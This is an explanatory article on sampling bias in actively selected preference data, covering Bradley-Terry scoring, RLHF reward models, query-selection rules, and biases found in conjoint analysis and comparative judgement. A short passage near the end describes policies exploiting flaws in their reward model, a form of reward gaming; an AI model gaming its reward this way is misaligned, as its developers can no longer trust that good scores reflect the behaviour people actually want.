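# Sampling bias from actively selected preference data

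## How preference queries are chosen and what is learned from them

Preference learning estimates what people value from the choices they make between options. It is best known for its use in training language models. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and engineers fit a scoring function to the picks. Market researchers use similar methods for products, and examiners for students' work. Because human judgements take time and money, many systems use active selection, which chooses comparisons by a rule meant to make each answer more informative. The usual baseline is random sampling, which gives every available comparison the same chance of being chosen. An actively selected dataset may not resemble the target distribution, which is the set of cases where the learned preferences will later be used. Sampling bias is the error caused by this mismatch.

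### From choices to scores

A query is one comparison put to a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. This kind of label includes no grade or reason, so it doesn't show whether the person chose that answer for the correct name or for the caveat.

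Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. People also tend to be more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. For example, people who guess different weights for an object tend to agree on which of two objects is heavier.

Turning choices into numbers takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each item has a score $s$, and the probability that a person prefers item A to item B is

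$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The log-odds that a judge prefers A to B equal A's score minus B's. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) gives an example with three fictional pieces of student work that score 1.65 (A), −0.72 (B) and 1.54 (C). The gap between A and B is 2.37, so a judge picks A over B with probability 0.91. The gap between A and C is only 0.11, so a judge picks A over C with probability 0.53. Under the model, a judge picks C over A 47% of the time, so that choice is not necessarily a mistake.

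The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with only $n-1$ free numbers. For 100 items, that means 99 numbers instead of 4,950. This reduction lets an analyst predict the outcome of pairs that nobody has judged, but it is also a strong assumption. If people's preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can reproduce them.

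### Reward models and policies

A language model can produce endlessly many responses, so nobody can keep a separate score for each. Engineers instead train a reward model, which computes a score $r(x,y)$ from the text of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a "head" that produces a single number. Then they adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to minimising

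$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response the person preferred, $y_i^{-}$ the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Fitting it is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Features on which the responses agree drop out, so comparing two responses of equal length gives no information about how much people care about length.

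The reward model then serves to train a policy, the model whose behaviour the developers want to shape. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and the KL term measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. Without that penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, is a common way to optimise this objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same objective to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using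 the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's in place of a separate reward model. DPO still learns from the comparisons people labelled, so the way those comparisons were chosen still affects the result.

### Conjoint analysis and comparative judgement

Researchers in two older fields have studied chosen comparisons for decades. One is conjoint analysis, a market research method that estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its appeal, called the feature's partworth. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) uses the example of a laptop bag with nine yes-or-no features, such as a handle or a mesh pocket, and a price of 100 or 70 dollars. If the 30-dollar saving is worth 20 points to a buyer and a handle is worth 10, the buyer would pay about 15 dollars for the handle. In adaptive conjoint analysis, software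 picks each respondent's next pair of bags based on their earlier answers. Respondents usually report how strongly they prefer one bag, as well as which one they prefer. The method made up 37 percent of the sales of its vendor, Sawtooth Software, in 2001, and its selection rule dated back to a program for the Apple II.

Comparative judgement is a way of marking essays and other open-ended work. Assessors see two pieces at a time and say which is better on a broad criterion, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their decisions into a score for every piece. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* (Gray, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs are usually chosen at random. Adaptive versions also exist, including the paper's own system, which shows assessors the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

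### Why labels are scarce, and how selection works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. This can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would have been too expensive. Instead, they ran a loop in which the policy acted, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained on the reward model's predictions. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query, and an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment.

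Comparing two long language-model responses takes much more reading than comparing two short clips but yields no more information, because a binary choice carries at most one bit (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). The number of possible queries grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 1,000 essays make 499,500 pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per item generally suffice. For 1,000 essays that is 10,000 comparisons, about 2 percent of the possible pairs, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which pairs to include.

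Most active methods work from a pool, a fixed set of unlabelled queries. The current model gives every query in the pool a score for how useful its answer would be. People label the query with the highest score, the engineers refit the model with the new answer, and the scoring starts again, until the budget runs out. In symbols, the next query is

$$q_{t+1} = \arg\max_{q \in \mathcal{C}_t} A_t(q)$$

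where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the pool at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the scoring rule.

Refitting a large network after every answer takes too long, so engineers collect labels in batches. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reduces the computation needed for refitting by freezing the underlying language model and updating only small reward heads on top of it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used batches of 50 queries in its experiments, with random sampling from the same pool as a baseline. Engineers commonly fill a batch with the queries that score highest individually, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. Each query is scored without considering the rest of the batch, so the batch can contain many near-copies of one promising query.

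### Three selection rules

Adaptive conjoint analysis chooses queries by utility balance, which means picking the pair whose members are closest in estimated utility. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the pair with a predicted win probability nearest to 50/50. The rule favors close pairs because a comparison with win probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)$ to the sum that determines how precise an item's score is, and this quantity peaks at $p = 1/2$. In Jones and Davies's example, the close pair, A and C, contributes 0.2491, about three times the 0.0819 from the lopsided pair, A and B.

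Balance alone can mislead, however. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues give the information in a query as

$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Two nearly identical responses are perfectly balanced, but $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero and the answer is worthless.

A model may also predict 50/50 either because it has too few comparisons of that kind or because people are really split. More data would remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, but would not reduce the second, which comes from noise in people's answers. Some of that noise is error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. A rule that selects queries by total uncertainty alone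 can keep returning to noisy ones. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) set out to fix this problem in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*.

Ensemble disagreement is a cheap way to go after the epistemic part. Engineers train several reward models on the same task, with different random starting points or resampled data, and select the query on which their predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues did this with the predicted winner of each pair. Work on language models often tracks the spread of the rewards themselves, so that with $K$ ensemble members

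$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is their average. There is a trap in this version. Adding a constant to all of one member's rewards leaves its fit unchanged, so members can drift apart without disagreeing about a single comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore penalises rewards that stray from zero.

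Expected information gain, the rule that Houlsby and colleagues proposed under the name BALD, makes the separation explicit. It scores a query $q$, given the data $D$ so far, by

$$H[\,y \mid q, D\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[H[\,y \mid q, \theta\,]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer $y$ ranges from zero bits (certain) to one bit (50/50). The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the noise, meaning the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known, averaged over the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty. This difference also equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters from learning the answer, but entropies over a two-valued answer are far easier to compute than entropies over thousands of parameters.

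Some made-up numbers show how much the rules can differ. Each row is a query, and the ensemble members predict the probability that the first response wins.

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Members split on the winner? | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.90 | 0.90 | No | 0 bits |
| All 0.52 | 0.52 | No | 0 bits |
| Half 0.52, half 0.48 | 0.50 | Evenly | 0.001 bits |
| Half 0.90, half 0.10 | 0.50 | Evenly | 0.53 bits |

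Utility balance hardly distinguishes the last three queries. Disagreement about the winner narrows the choice to the last two. Only information gain singles out the final row, where each half of the ensemble is confident and one half must be badly wrong. Even this rule depends on the model's assumptions about noise. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that people's answers are noisy but the reward is not. Some other researchers also put noise in the reward, so they divide the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

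### What the rules leave out

None of these formulas has a term for how often a kind of case will come up in use. Houlsby and colleagues present this as an advantage of the information-theoretic approach, since a researcher may not know the eventual task or test data in advance. It also means that selection influences which cases end up in the dataset. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows people pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. Selecting pairs by information gain automatically leads to pairs that differ on the features the researchers wanted to learn about, as the design intends.

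Suppose nine in ten prompts in a pool are routine requests on which the reward model already predicts people's choices with confidence, and the tenth touches on something contested. Utility balance will select most of its queries from the contested tenth. The reward model's fit is then an average over those labelled queries, whereas the policy's objective is an average over the prompts in $\rho$ and the policy's own responses to them. The selection rule therefore determines which prompts the data cover, without regard to which prompts the policy will face.

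## What it means for chosen preference data to be biased

A developer who has trained a reward model will want to know how often it disagrees with people in the cases where it will be used. This disagreement rate is an average over the target distribution, but the developer has labels only for the queries that a selection rule picked. Averaging the model's errors over those queries usually gives the wrong rate.

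### The target risk and the plain average

Let $\ell(q)$ be the model's expected loss on query $q$. The loss can be the logarithmic one from training, or simply 1 when the model picks a different response from the person and 0 when they agree. The target risk is the average of this loss over the target distribution $p$:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim p}\big[\ell(q)\big]$$

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, contrast this quantity with the plain average that almost all research on active learning uses,

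$$\tilde R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m$$

where $L_m$ is the observed loss on the $m$-th chosen query.

If the queries are a random sample from the target, $\tilde R$ is an unbiased estimate of $r$. Suppose instead that the rule picks queries from some other distribution $s$, and let $w(q) = s(q)/p(q)$. A query with $w = 4$ turns up four times as often among the labels as it does in use. Since $w$ averages 1 over the target,

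$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R] - r = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}_p(w, \ell)$$

The gap is the covariance between how over-sampled a query is and how badly the model does on it. It is zero if the over-sampled queries are, on average, no harder or easier than the rest. The gap doesn't depend on the number of labels $M$, so the plain average still converges to the wrong value as more labels are collected by the same rule.

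### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose that 80% of prompts in the target are ordinary and 20% are contested. People prefer the more detailed of two responses 70% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 45% of the time on contested ones. A fixed model that always favours the more detailed response therefore errs on 30% of ordinary prompts and 55% of contested ones. Now suppose an active selection rule that favours close calls reverses the shares, so that 80% of the selected prompts are contested.

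| | Ordinary (error 30%) | Contested (error 55%) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 35% |
| Share of chosen queries | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 50% |

The model disagrees with people on 35% of the cases it will encounter, but a developer who takes the plain average of the selected labels will report 50%. With 100 labels, that estimate has a standard error of 5 points. With 10,000 labels, it falls to half a point, and the developer can report a 95% interval of 49% to 51%, whose lower end is about 14 points above the true rate.

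The plain average can also distort comparisons between models. A model that always favours the shorter response errs on 70% of ordinary prompts and 45% of contested ones, so its error in the target is 65%. On the chosen queries its error is 50%, the same as that of a model that always favours the longer response.

### Why the plain average usually overstates error

Most selection rules pick queries on which the model is uncertain, and those tend to be the ones it gets wrong. The covariance is then positive and the plain average comes out too high, as Farquhar and colleagues observed in their experiments. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a related pattern in training process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. Training loss on actively selected data stayed about 0.05 above the loss on the same amount of randomly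 selected data, yet the model with the higher loss did better on a benchmark, so choosing between the two by training loss would have favored the worse one.

A rule that favors easy queries biases the average in the opposite direction. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) describes a rule that keeps a pair only if a reference model assigns its two responses clearly different probabilities, after adjusting for length, because people's preferences on such pairs tend to be clearer. An average over these pairs would probably understate error. In the example, a rule that picked only ordinary prompts would give 30% instead of the true 35%.

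*Active Testing* (2021) argues that this kind of bias does far more harm in testing than in training. One reason is that a flexible model can learn both kinds of prompt from almost any mixture of them, whereas the figure reported from a test depends directly on the mixture. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same problem in language models, where a plain average over actively chosen test inputs also gives a biased estimate of the model's error.

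### Parameters, policies and stated confidence

Training usually minimises the plain average, so it finds the best parameters for the chosen queries. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) define active learning bias at this level, as a higher expected loss in the target for a model trained on chosen data than for the best model of the same form. They are mainly interested in whether the excess loss remains as the data grow without limit. It disappears if the model can match people's answers on both kinds of prompt, because the model will then reach the same parameters from either mixture, given enough data. A simpler model has to compromise between the two kinds, and the compromise depends on the mixture. Similarly, if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't quite fit, two ways of choosing comparisons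 can produce different leaderboard rankings from the same voters, however many votes they cast, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*.

A biased reward doesn't always make a worse policy. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the policy trained on it stays the same. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore measure the harm by comparing policies. With $\theta$ for the learned reward parameters and $\theta^\star$ for the true ones, the loss is

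$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^\star}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy under the learned reward and $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ the best under the true one.

Even without sampling bias, a reward model's measured accuracy is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a policy can improve very slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. So a developer can infer little about the policy's quality from the 15-point overstatement in the example.

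Biased sampling can make confidence intervals much less reliable than stated. Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of ten language models, with 10,000 comparisons per trial and a reward model in place of voters. They built 90% confidence intervals for the 45 differences between the models' scores and recorded how often the worst interval contained the true value. It did so only 40% of the time when nine in ten comparisons were between the five current leaders and the analysis ignored this. The rate was 50% under a rule that favoured closely scored pairs, and 88% under a third rule, which happened to spread comparisons almost evenly. The usual interval formula accounts for chance variation around the estimate, but not for bias in the estimate itself.

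### Choosing a target

None of these errors has a definite size until the target is specified, and for preference data that means specifying the prompts, the pairs of responses and the people who judge them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, are unusually explicit about the pairs. On their website, users type any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site shows closely matched models together more often because they take more votes to separate. But the stated target is a uniform distribution over pairs of models, so a pair with ten times the votes of another should have no more weight in the ranking. This target is a convention, and it makes a pair of obscure models count as much as the two that people use most. The prompts come from whoever visits the site, and 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English.

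Which prompts and responses are relevant for a reward model depends on how it is used. Razin and colleagues note that during policy training it scores only the current policy's responses to prompts in the policy's training set, so its accuracy on a benchmark with other prompts and other models' responses may be misleading. If the developer instead uses it to pick the best of several responses after deployment, the relevant prompts are the ones users send.

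The target also depends on whose preferences are being measured. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a detailed answer that suits one user may seem too long to another, so the 45% in the example describes a particular population and could be 60% in another. Liu and colleagues, in the statistical review of RLHF that supplied the South African example, discuss active selection methods that choose an annotator along with each comparison, favouring people whose expertise should make their judgment more useful. The resulting dataset over-represents experts, and whether that is a bias depends on whose preferences the system is supposed to serve.

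The target also moves during training. The labelled responses usually come from an initial policy $\pi^1$. After some updates the policy has become $\pi^i$ and writes different responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that fit best on pairs from $\pi^1$ with the parameters $\theta^*$ that fit best on pairs from $\pi^i$. By definition,

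$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the expected loss on pairs from the current policy. They expect equality only at the first step as a rule, even with unlimited labels. If a policy learns to answer everything at length, for instance, the reward model will spend its time ranking long answers against each other, and comparisons of long with short answers will be of little help. Random sampling from the original pool makes the labels representative of the pool, but the pool itself goes out of date.

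### Other errors that look similar

Sampling bias can occur even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, as they may have in the example. Because people disagree, even the best possible model, which sides with the majority on each kind of prompt, errs on 33% of the target queries and 42% of the chosen queries.

Annotator error is a fault in the labels, but selection can make it worse. To save money, some developers replace human annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better response. Du and colleagues show that a judge's errors can cancel out under one distribution of comparisons but not another. Suppose a judge picks the detailed response 2 percentage points too rarely on ordinary prompts and 8 points too often on contested ones. The target is 80% ordinary prompts and 20% contested ones, so the judge's average lean there is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. The chosen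 queries reverse those proportions, so the average becomes 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 8 = 6 points towards detail. Checking the average lean on a random sample from the target would not reveal this bias.

Overfitting usually makes training loss too low, because a model fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can partly cancel the effect of choosing hard queries. The always-detail model can't overfit, because nobody fitted it to the labels, so its 15-point gap is entirely sampling bias. The standard remedy for overfitting is to measure error on held-out data, but this doesn't help with sampling bias if the same rule chose the held-out queries.

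A policy can also exploit flaws in its reward model, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) links this exploitation to policies drifting beyond the responses their reward model learned from. Exploitation can happen even with randomly sampled labels, whereas sampling bias is present before any policy has trained on the rewards. The two are still related, because Ackermann and colleagues treat exploitation as a consequence of distribution shift, and the choice of queries affects where the reward model's flaws lie.

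### Unrepresentative queries and adaptive dependence

The calculation in the example used only the shares of ordinary and contested prompts. A developer could have fixed the 20/80 split in advance, picked prompts at random within each kind, and gotten the same 50%. Active systems usually also use each answer to decide what to ask next. This creates adaptive dependence, in which later queries depend on earlier answers and the noise in them, so one careless click can change the rest of the dataset.

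Sloman and colleagues analyse a case with unrepresentative queries and no adaptive dependence. An experimenter wants to learn how an outcome varies with an input $x$, using a polynomial model with noise of known size, and picks each input by expected information gain. For this model the rule amounts to choosing the $x$ that maximises

$$\phi(x)^\top S_t\, \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the polynomial terms and $S_t$ is the remaining uncertainty about their coefficients. Each observation reduces $S_t$ by an amount that depends on the input but not on the outcome. The experimenter can therefore write down the whole sequence of inputs before taking a single measurement. If the model is a straight line, every input in the sequence lies at one end of the range or the other, even if most cases in use fall in the middle. Choices under the Bradley-Terry model don't have this convenient property,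 because the information in a comparison depends on $p(1-p)$, and the estimate of $p$ comes from earlier answers.

Choosing what to sample based on earlier results can also cause bias by itself. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, study rules that are more likely to sample an option again if its results so far have been good. They prove that although each draw comes from the option's true distribution, the option's sample average is below its true mean in expectation, unless the number of draws from it doesn't depend on its own results. An option that starts with bad luck gets few further draws to correct its average, while one that starts with good luck gets many, which pull its average back down.

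## When the next comparison depends on earlier answers

The negative bias that Nie and colleagues proved applies to the average result of a single option. Preference learning usually estimates scores for many items together, from comparisons between the items. Choosing comparisons based on earlier answers can then push all the estimates upwards, or push them apart, even if people compare every item and the model describes their answers correctly. The clearest evidence comes from conjoint analysis and comparative judgement, where researchers found the effect in simulations and then looked for it in answers from real shoppers and examiners.

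### Two features and two questions

Hauser and Toubia start with a product with only two features, worth $w_1$ and $w_2$ points to a buyer. Feature 1 is worth more than feature 2, but less than twice as much. The buyer reports how many points better one product is than another, and each report equals the true difference plus an error that averages zero.

Under utility balance, the first question compares a product that has only feature 1 with a product that has only feature 2, because that pair is the closest in estimated utility. The answer is $a = w_1 - w_2 + e$, where $e$ is the error. If $a$ is positive, feature 2 looks less valuable. The closest remaining pair is a product with feature 2 and one without it, so the software asks about that pair next. If $a$ is negative, it asks about feature 1 instead. It then combines the two answers to work out the other feature's value.

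Suppose a mesh pocket is worth 12 points and a handle 10, and the error in the first answer is equally likely to be +6 or −6. For simplicity, the second answer has no error.

| Error | First answer (pocket minus handle) | Second question is about | Estimate for pocket | Estimate for handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 8 | Handle | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 |
| −6 | −4 | Pocket | 12 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| Average | 2 | | 15 | 13 |

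Both answers are right on average, but both estimates average 3 points too high. If the software always asked about the handle second, it would estimate the pocket at 18 or 6, which averages to the correct 12. Under the adaptive rule, it instead asks directly about whichever feature the error made look worse. The error then goes into the estimate of the other feature and always raises it.

In general, if $f$ is the distribution of the error, the biases are

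$$\int_{w_2-w_1}^{\infty} e\,f(e)\,de \quad\text{for } w_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_{-\infty}^{w_2-w_1} e\,f(e)\,de \quad\text{for } w_2$$

Both values are too high by the same number of points because the error averages zero. Those points are a larger share of the smaller value, so the handle is 30% too high and the pocket is 25% too high. The proof is in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*. Its last sentence wrongly states that the larger value has more relative bias, but the inequality just above it shows the opposite.

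### The winner's curse

With ten features, the software can choose from hundreds of questions, and it picks the one whose predicted answer is closest to zero. Some pairs are truly close, while others only appear close because of earlier errors. Choosing the prediction closest to zero favours the second kind, so the true difference is on average larger than predicted. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of several bidders for an oil field is likely to be the one who overestimated its value most.

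The respondent's answer to the chosen question therefore tends to be larger than the software predicted, and the software raises its estimates for the features on the better side. Hauser and Toubia had no general proof that this produces an upward bias with many features, so they simulated 1,000 respondents with identical tastes, who valued ten features at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 points. Each respondent answered 20 adaptively chosen questions, with errors that had a standard deviation of 20 points, and Hauser and Toubia estimated the values with an ordinary regression. Four of the ten features show the pattern.

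| Feature | True value | Estimate | Excess | True worth in dollars | Estimated worth in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18% | 15 | 15 |
| 30-dollar saving | 20 | 23.6 | 18% | 30 | 30 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 11% | 75 | 70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 12% | 150 | 142 |

Every estimated value is too high in points, but the expensive features' values are too low in dollars. The analyst converts points to dollars by dividing by the value of the 30-dollar saving. The estimate of that small value is 18% too high, a larger percentage error than for the expensive features. A manufacturer who could add the boot for 145 dollars would wrongly leave it out.

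Hauser and Toubia ran four tests to isolate the cause. Three of them used a similar simulation with ten adaptive questions per person, where the estimates averaged 4.21 points too high. When the software picked at random among the candidate questions instead of taking the closest pair, the bias fell to 0.11 points. It also disappeared when every question had the same number of features on each side. A surprisingly large answer to a balanced question like this raises some values and lowers others by a similar amount, so the average stays about the same.

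Hauser and Toubia also varied the number of questions. The bias grew over roughly the first 20, then levelled off and declined slightly by the fortieth. They expect it to vanish if a respondent answers all 1,470 possible questions, because the software then has nothing left to select. By contrast, the error of the plain average in the example with ordinary and contested prompts stays the same however many labels the rule collects.

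The last test separates the effect of adaptive dependence from that of unrepresentative queries. Hauser and Toubia kept the questions the software had chosen but drew new errors for the answers. The questions were as unrepresentative as before, but they no longer depended on the errors in the answers. The bias became statistically insignificant, at −0.48 points for the questions from the first simulation and 0.20 for those from the second.

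### Adaptive questions with real shoppers

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed a field study of laptop bags, in which 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered adaptive ones. The adaptive group's values were 42% larger on average. A handle was valued at about $28 in the adaptive group and $16 in the other, so a firm planning to charge $20 for a handle would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

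The winner's curse probably doesn't explain all of that 42%, which is far more than the 11% to 18% in the simulation. The two groups were different people, and a few features came out lower in the adaptive group. Small values tended to have a larger percentage excess, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and not statistically significant. People may also stretch their answers to fill the response scale, which would bias the results in the same direction. Hauser and Toubia call the comparison only suggestive. They estimate the bias from adaptive dependence at 12% to 18%, compared with a typical response error of about 21% of total utility, and conclude that the bias affects only decisions that are highly sensitive to the estimates.

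Still, the adaptive questions had little benefit to offset the bias. Close pairs have an advantage in either-or choices, but not in questions where people report how much they prefer one option. In the simulation, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design. In the field study, respondents' errors were 16% larger on adaptive questions.

Pooling respondents introduces another bias in the opposite direction, even if their answers contain no errors. In the two-feature case, the software asks directly about the pocket only if a person values it less than the handle. If people's values are spread evenly within $\delta$ points of the mean, the average value among those who get this question is $\delta/3$ points below the mean. Hauser and Toubia separated the two biases by holding the questions fixed and redrawing the errors, the people's true values, or both.

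| Redrawn after the software chose the questions | Average bias in individual estimates | Bias in pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +6.3 points | −41% |
| Errors in the answers | −0.5 points | −42% |
| People's true values | +6.9 points | +2% |
| Both | +0.1 points | +1% |

Individual estimates are biased because the questions are correlated with the errors in people's answers, whereas the pooled bias arises because the questions are correlated with what people really value, so more careful respondents would not remove it. In the laptop-bag data, the same adaptive answers gave values 42% above those from the fixed design when the analysts averaged individual estimates, and 53% below them when they pooled everyone into one regression. In a simulation, hierarchical Bayes, which pulls each person's estimates towards the population average, also gave population averages that were too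 low. However, Qing Liu, Thomas Otter and Greg Allenby have since disputed on Bayesian grounds that adaptive questions need any correction.

Hauser and Toubia found no such problem when respondents simply chose a product. In their simulation, 200 respondents each made 16 choices among four products, and the errors from an adaptive rule did not differ significantly from those of a fixed design. But that rule did not work by finding the closest pair, and the analysis used hierarchical Bayes. In comparative judgement, where judges also make plain choices, pairing items by closeness has caused a large bias.

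### How close pairs stretch a scale

Examiners who use comparative judgement need to know how far to trust the resulting scores, and most rely on scale separation reliability (SSR). *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives it as

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \mathrm{MSE}}{S^2}$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. It is meant to be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality.

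*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that built the first full adaptive system. In its main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios. The system paired portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it used Swiss pairing, a method from chess tournaments, to match portfolios with the same number of wins. After that, it matched portfolios whose estimated scores were about 0.67 apart, which gives the higher-scoring one 2 to 1 odds of winning. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives an SSR of 0.95, a very high value for school examinations.

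Adaptive pairing can increase $S^2$ without making the scores more accurate. If judges decided by tossing coins, about a quarter of essays would win 12 or more of 20 rounds by luck, however they were paired. But an essay's Bradley-Terry score also depends on its opponents, because the model sets the score so that the essay's predicted wins against them add up to its actual wins. An essay that wins 12 of 20 against average opponents gets a score of $\ln(12/8) \approx 0.41$. Adaptive pairing tends to match it with other lucky essays, and if their scores also average about 0.41, its score rises to around 0.82. Those opponents met lucky essays too, so their scores also rise, while the scores of unlucky essays fall in the same way.

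The standard errors barely reflect this. They depend on $p(1-p)$, and the two estimated scores in each pair are close, so the formula treats every comparison as highly informative. The numerator of the SSR then grows with the spread, and the ratio approaches 1.

Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, demonstrated the effect by simulation in 2015. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report that random judgements could produce an SSR above 0.8, even though the true reliability of such judgements is zero.

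### A test with GCSE essays

Alastair Pollitt, who first proposed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello then collected real judgements of 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Eighteen examiners compared pairs chosen by an adaptive rule, with about 14 judgements per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared random pairs, with about 13 per essay. Examiners from the adaptive study also judged 20 of the essays in a round robin, which compared nearly every essay with every other. This left almost no room for selection, so the round robin gives a check on how far apart the essays are.

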